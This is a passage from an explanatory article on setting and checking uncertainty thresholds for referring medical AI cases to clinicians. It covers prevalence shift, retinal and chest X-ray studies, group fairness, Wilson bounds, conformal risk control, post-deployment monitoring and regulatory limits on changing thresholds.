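With the costs from the cystoscopy example, the system should refer patients whose true probability of disease is between 0.075 and 0.85. After the move to the hospital with less disease, the right limits on the model's own scale are 0.47 and 0.98. If staff keep the old limits, clinicians read many images that the system could have cleared, and the system automatically calls some patients positive when their chance of disease is only 34%. Moving to a hospital with more disease is more dangerous, because the system then clears patients whose risk is 37%.

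A hospital that knows its own prevalence can correct the probabilities by multiplying or dividing the odds by 11. The correction works only if prevalence is all that changed. It also doesn't apply to scores that measure disagreement between networks, because they have no such simple link to prevalence.

### New photographs, same disease

In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) tested referral on two public collections of retinal photographs, APTOS and DDR. RETFound is a large model that other researchers had trained on retinal images. Mardhani left it unchanged and trained small classifiers on its output to detect moderate or worse retinopathy.

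One classifier used SNGP, a method meant to make a network less certain about images unlike those it learned from. After training on APTOS, it missed 3 of the 154 diseased photographs in a set of 366. Referring the 73 photographs with the highest entropy removed all three misses and left 14 false alarms.

Without retraining, the same classifier missed 616 of 844 diseased photographs in DDR. Referring the most uncertain 20% would have sent clinicians 375 photographs, including only 97 of those misses (16%), fewer than a random 20% would be expected to include. The referrals also included 78 of the 137 false alarms. A different uncertainty score, the variance, caught 138 of the misses, about as many as expected by chance.

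A second classifier, which was Bayesian, stayed useful on DDR. It learned a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. It missed 129 diseased photographs, and referring 20% reduced that to 72. But Mardhani had trained this classifier on DDR's own photographs, so the comparison is better evidence for using local data and doesn't show that Bayesian methods transfer better.

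Mardhani also referred a fixed 20% of cases in each collection. A hospital that instead reused a value of τ from another site could have had a different referral rate as well as a poor ranking of cases.

### Could a lower decision threshold do the same job?

A system can also avoid misses by calling more patients positive, without using an uncertainty score. Mardhani tested this on the APTOS photographs with the SNGP classifier.

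| Approach | Diseased photographs missed | False alarms | Photographs for clinicians to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decision threshold | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| Decision threshold lowered to 0.20 | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| Most uncertain 20% referred | 0 | 14 | 73 |

Both changes remove the misses, so the choice depends on the other two columns. If each photograph is one patient and every positive call leads to an appointment with an eye specialist, the lower decision threshold produces 221 appointments. Referral produces 143 directly, plus 25 more if clinicians correctly identify the diseased photographs among the 73 referred. Referral therefore adds 73 readings and avoids 53 appointments, which is worthwhile if a reading takes three minutes and an appointment takes half an hour.

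The APTOS figures are probably optimistic, because Mardhani chose this version of the classifier for its sensitivity, apparently on the same 366 photographs. On DDR, the Bayesian classifier reached zero misses only at a decision threshold of 0.03, where it raised 979 false alarms among 1,034 healthy photographs. Referral left 72 misses but only 194 false alarms. Mardhani argues that a fall in misses alone is not evidence that an uncertainty method works, and that teams should compare misses, false alarms and readings together.

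### Ranking positive and negative predictions separately

Referring more patients can make results worse when the images come from a new place. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, trained a network on retinal photographs from the United States and tested it on APTOS, a dataset from India. Its AUROC was 0.94 on all the Indian photographs, 0.91 when it kept only the half it was most confident about, and 0.82 when it kept only the most confident 30%.

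Srivastava and colleagues traced the fall to a difference between the two kinds of error. The network was mostly uncertain about the diseased eyes it missed, so referral removed them. But it was very confident about many of its false alarms, and it was more confident when it wrongly called some healthy Indian eyes diseased than when it correctly called other eyes healthy. As the system referred more photographs, these false alarms made up a growing share of those it kept.

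In Mardhani's experiment, the confident errors were missed cases of disease. Whether confident errors are misses or false alarms probably depends on how the new images shift the model's scores. If scores rise, healthy patients end up far on the diseased side of the decision threshold, and if they fall, diseased patients end up far on the healthy side. Either way, a model with an entropy threshold refers the cases scored near 0.5 and does not refer the confident errors.

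Srivastava and colleagues tested split referral as a remedy. The system ranks its positive and negative predictions separately by uncertainty and refers the same share of each. Suppose it calls 600 photographs healthy and 400 diseased, and the clinic can read 300. A single threshold might refer 270 of the "healthy" photographs and 30 of the "diseased" ones. Split referral refers 30% of each group, or 180 and 120, so each kind of prediction has its own τ.

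| Method | Retina: AUROC | Retina: accuracy | Chest X-ray: AUROC | Chest X-ray: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Single ranking, with dropout | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Split referral | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Network retrained with unlabelled new images | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Each figure is an average over all referral rates. Split referral did nearly as well as retraining and needed no new training. Dropout didn't help.

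Srivastava and colleagues show that if a higher predicted probability still means a higher chance of disease, accuracy under split referral keeps rising as the system refers more cases. The SNGP classifier barely met that condition on DDR, where its AUROC was 0.58, so split referral probably would not have helped. Equal shares are also only a rough rule. If most errors are false alarms, or if a miss is far worse than a false alarm, the cost rule will give unequal shares.

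Prevalence also fell sharply in the chest X-ray test, where 46–59% of the training images were positive but only 2–12% of the new ones were. The table reports AUROC and balanced accuracy, which don't depend on prevalence, so it doesn't show the fall in precision that a hospital would notice. For example, a system with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a precision of 90% when half the patients are ill, but 32% when 5% are.

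### One threshold for several diseases

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, and a model's uncertainty may differ greatly between them. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* sets an entropy threshold for each of four findings in three public datasets. The table gives the share of images referred, with the threshold τ in brackets.

| Finding | PadChest | NIH ChestX-ray14 | MIMIC-CXR |
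|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 15.5% (0.58) | 25.2% (0.58) | 2.9% (0.66) |
| Fluid around the lungs | 36.0% (0.62) | 45.7% (0.64) | 3.0% (0.69) |
| Fluid in the lungs | 15.0% (0.69) | 29.4% (0.68) | 0.9% (0.69) |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 25.1% (0.63) | 43.0% (0.65) | 1.7% (0.69) |

For an enlarged heart, the same τ of 0.58 referred 15.5% of images in one dataset and 25.2% in another. For fluid in the lungs, a τ of 0.69 referred 15.0% in PadChest and 0.9% in MIMIC-CXR, although rounding τ can affect the rate this close to entropy's maximum of 0.693. Six of the 12 rates are above the study's default limit of 25%, so a limit met on calibration images may be exceeded on others.

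Referral also lowered AUROC in four of the 12 combinations. The largest fall, from 0.73 to 0.68, was for consolidation in the NIH images, after the system had referred 43% of them.

*Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (ApartsinProjects, 2026) describes both a shared threshold for all findings and a separate one for each, but it compares two kinds of uncertainty score, not the two kinds of threshold, so it can't show how much a hospital gains from disease-specific thresholds. The revised manuscript reports that balanced accuracy on the NIH images rose by 0.04 to 0.09 for all four findings when the system withheld its least certain 30% of predictions for each. The benefit also appeared in the other two datasets. These results are evidence for referral by finding, but only in comparison with no referral.

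The rule for combining findings also matters. The original system keeps an image if it is confident about at least one of the four findings, so a confident "no enlarged heart" is enough to keep an X-ray even when the system is uncertain about consolidation. A hospital could instead refer only the uncertain finding and accept the system's other three results, as long as a radiologist who opens the image for one finding doesn't read the whole image anyway.

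For rare diseases, a separate threshold may not be enough. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records and chest X-rays. The best standard model had an average AUROC of 0.739 when it decided every case, but 0.705 when averaged over the different referral rates.

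This happened because the models were often confident when wrong and uncertain when right, especially for rarer conditions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition that the model has seldom seen. It gives 20 of them a probability of 0.40 and the other 30 a probability of 0.05. The entropies are 0.67 and 0.20, so a threshold τ between them refers the first 20 patients but not the 30 the model missed. Lowering τ a little doesn't help, because the entropy is as low for the missed patients as for the healthy ones.

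The usual calibration figure didn't reveal this problem. Most patients don't have a rare condition, so a model that gives everyone a low probability can look well calibrated overall. When Lechuga López and colleagues gave rare positive cases more weight in training, the average AUROC with referral rose from 0.705 to 0.764, but the overall calibration error more than doubled. Temperature scaling left the AUROC at 0.705.

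### Groups of patients

A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still have different error rates for them at a shared threshold. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models in two hospitals that record patients' race. No model showed a statistically significant difference in AUROC between race groups at either hospital, but the false positive rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap among those models was 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

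Lotfinia and colleagues studied the decision threshold and did not test referral, but the same shift in scores would change which patients the system refers at a given τ. Suppose the model's odds of disease are twice as high in group B as in group A for equally ill patients. A healthy patient who would score 0.20 in group A would score 0.33 in group B, raising the entropy from 0.50 to 0.64. A diseased patient who would score 0.80 in group A would score 0.89 in group B, lowering the entropy from 0.50 to 0.35. With a τ of 0.55, the system would refer the healthy patient only in group B. With a τ of 0.45, it would refer the diseased patient only in group A.

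The group with the lowest false positive rate also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, so a shared threshold gives each group a different balance of false positives and missed cases. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the threshold in each group before retraining a model. They compared groups within one hospital at a time, because a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between groups. For example, all the Hispanic patients in their test data came from one of the two hospitals.

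Referring uncertain cases can widen an existing accuracy gap between groups of patients. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets, including one of about 157,000 chest X-rays. The task for the X-rays was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to rely on the tube and then miss fluid in patients who don't have one. These patients most need the diagnosis, because they may not have been treated yet.

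As the model kept fewer X-rays to classify itself, its average accuracy rose, but its accuracy in the worst-served group rose slightly at some thresholds and fell at others. In a language dataset where accuracy improved for every group, keeping half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

The system first refers the predictions it is least certain about, which are right about half the time. If a model is right about 80% of a group, removing these predictions raises its accuracy on the rest. If it is right about only 40 of 100 patients, the 30 least certain predictions might include 15 right ones, and accuracy on the remaining 70 patients would fall to 25 out of 70, or 36%. Referral therefore tends to help groups for which the model is already accurate. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate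 in every group, referral improved accuracy in all the groups, but that training needs a record of each patient's group.

Other groups may be referred too often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with few examples in the training data, so members of those groups wait longer for an answer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) adds that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to pass over people it would prefer not to serve. A hospital can look for both problems by reporting the referral rate and the miss rate for each group. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks measure fairness or referral but not both together, so a hospital is unlikely to learn from published results whether it has these problems.

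### Checking a threshold on local cases

Before a hospital relies on a threshold, it can run the system on its own past cases with known diagnoses. The observed result is only an estimate, so the hospital should compare the lower end of its plausible range with the standard. The one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound is a common way to calculate that lower end. If the system finds a share s of n diseased patients, the bound is

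[s + z²/(2n) − z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.645

If the system finds 90 of 100 diseased patients, the lower confidence bound on its sensitivity is 84%, which is below the 85% standard for English eye screening. If it finds 180 of 200, the observed sensitivity is still 90%, but the bound is 86%, which meets the standard.

A local test needs more patients when the system is only slightly above the standard. Showing that a system detects more than 85% of diseased patients takes about 140 diseased patients if it detects 90%, and about 860 if it detects 87%. Finding 140 diseased patients takes a sample of 1,400 where 10% of patients have the disease, and 14,000 where 1% do. Testing a group that makes up a twentieth of the patients takes a sample 20 times as large, unless the hospital deliberately collects more cases from that group.

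The share of errors that referral catches is even harder to measure, because a good model makes few errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, referring 18 of 1,000 images caught 12 of the model's 34 errors, or 35%, with a 95% interval of 21% to 52%.

The hospital also has to choose τ on a separate set of cases, because the bound is no longer valid if staff pick the best of several values on the same cases they use to calculate it.

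### A protocol that refers everything unless the system passes

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, made a system's permission to decide cases depend on a lower bound of this kind. Their system is a small language model that runs on a hospital's own computers. It takes a history, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis, then scores from 0 to 1 whether it has collected enough evidence to support a diagnosis. The system keeps cases with high scores.

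The protocol has four steps:

1. Staff rank 120 to 300 local cases with known diagnoses by score and fix the threshold that keeps the top half.
2. If the Wilson lower bound for accuracy on the kept cases is at least 95%, the system may decide cases that pass the threshold.
3. If it isn't, the system runs each consultation five times, ranks the cases by how well the answers agree, and takes the test again.
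4. If it fails again, clinicians review every case while staff look for the cause and recalibrate.

Qiu and colleagues randomly split each collection of cases 200 times, using one part for the test and the other to check whether the system met its guarantee.

| Cases | Cases used for the test | Passed with one run | Referred everything | Passed but fell short on the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
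| Seven common acute conditions | 300 | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 300 | 17.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Liver cancer | 120 | 28% | 72% | 0% |
| Mixed specialties, target lowered to 90% | 150 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

For abdominal pain, most of the splits that failed with one run passed with five, because the model sometimes read the same ultrasound findings differently between runs. Repeated runs didn't help with the mixed specialties, where the model was too weak to reach the right diagnosis.

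The liver result shows how little room for error a small test leaves. The test used half of the 120 cases, and the system had to be right on all 60 to put the lower bound above 95%. Across the whole liver collection, it kept 91 cases and got one wrong, so it failed whenever that case landed in the test. With 150 kept cases, it can make three errors and still pass. If the target rises to 98%, it can make none, which is why the protocol then referred every case in more than 85% of the splits for the first two collections.

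Qiu and colleagues also changed the mix of patients. When they added more people with a rarer liver cancer that the model often mistook for the common one, accuracy on the kept cases fell from 98.9% to 88.3%. Without the imaging results, it fell to 84.6%. In both situations the protocol referred every case in nearly every split. They also found that searching the local cases for the threshold that keeps the most patients made the system fall short much more often than fixing the share of patients kept at half in advance.

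The test and follow-up cases came from the same collections, so although the system rarely missed its target, the results don't show how often this would happen at a hospital whose patients change after the test. The 95% target is also an average over the cases the system kept. All the liver cases it kept were the common cancer, so passing the test is no evidence of its accuracy on the rare one.

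### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps the average of some loss below a limit, α. It doesn't require calibrated probabilities or assumptions about the model. In *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues used it on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that can show any of 23 kinds of diagnosis. Their system lists every diagnosis whose probability is above a threshold t, and the loss is the share of a patient's true diagnoses missing from the list.

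Raising t shortens the lists and can only increase the loss. The team therefore picks the highest t that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × (average loss on n calibration cases) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra terms add a safety margin for small samples. With α = 10%, the average loss must be at most 9.1% on 100 calibration cases and at most 9.91% on 1,000. With fewer than nine cases, no threshold qualifies. At the same α, Pham and colleagues' lists contained 2.9 diagnoses on average, and the share of missed findings on new ECGs was close to the target.

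A hospital can apply the method to τ if it picks a loss that never falls as τ rises, such as the share of all patients whom the system keeps and wrongly clears. The miss rate among retained patients is unsuitable because it can fall as τ rises. With 1,000 calibration patients and a 1% limit on the share wrongly cleared, the hospital would choose the highest τ at which the system wrongly clears no more than nine of them.

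The guarantee is weaker than the Wilson test in one respect because it holds on average over many possible calibration sets, whereas the Wilson bound builds in 95% confidence. A particular hospital's threshold may therefore be somewhat above the limit. The guarantee also averages over patients and diagnoses. Pham and colleagues point out that missing a heart attack matters more than missing a minor abnormality, but they leave separate limits for each diagnosis to later work.

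Both methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that the calibration cases and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. A new scanner or a change in prevalence breaks this condition. If the disease becomes three times as common and nothing else changes, a τ that wrongly cleared nine patients in 1,000 will wrongly clear about 27, nearly three times the limit. Staff can't detect this from the calibration inequality, because they calculated it on the old patients.

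### After deployment

The referral rate is the easiest thing to monitor because it requires no diagnoses. If τ is fixed and referrals rise from 15% to 25% in a month, something about the images, patients or software has probably changed. A rule that always refers the most uncertain 15% can't reveal such a change, as with Maganti's damaged retinal images. A steady rate doesn't prove that the system is safe either, since the classifier in Mardhani's study was confident about most of the patients it missed.

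Clinicians therefore also need to read a random sample of the cases that the system has cleared. If they read 300 and find no missed disease, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of cleared patients have the disease. At three minutes per case, this takes 15 hours. To be equally confident about each scanner or patient group separately, they need to read 300 cases from each.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. If a hospital tests a stable system every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. After a first failed check, staff can read a second sample and refer more cases in the meantime. If they then choose a new τ, they need to test it on fresh cases.

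Changing τ in an approved device may also require regulatory review, because it can alter the sensitivity and specificity on which the approval was based. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can instead authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, how they will test them, and the benefits and risks. Such a plan could allow each hospital to set τ from local cases within stated limits.

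The EU's AI Act similarly treats a change as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment. Before buying a system, a hospital should therefore ask the manufacturer which thresholds the hospital may adjust, and over what range. If no value in the approved range passes the local test, the hospital can still have clinicians read every case.
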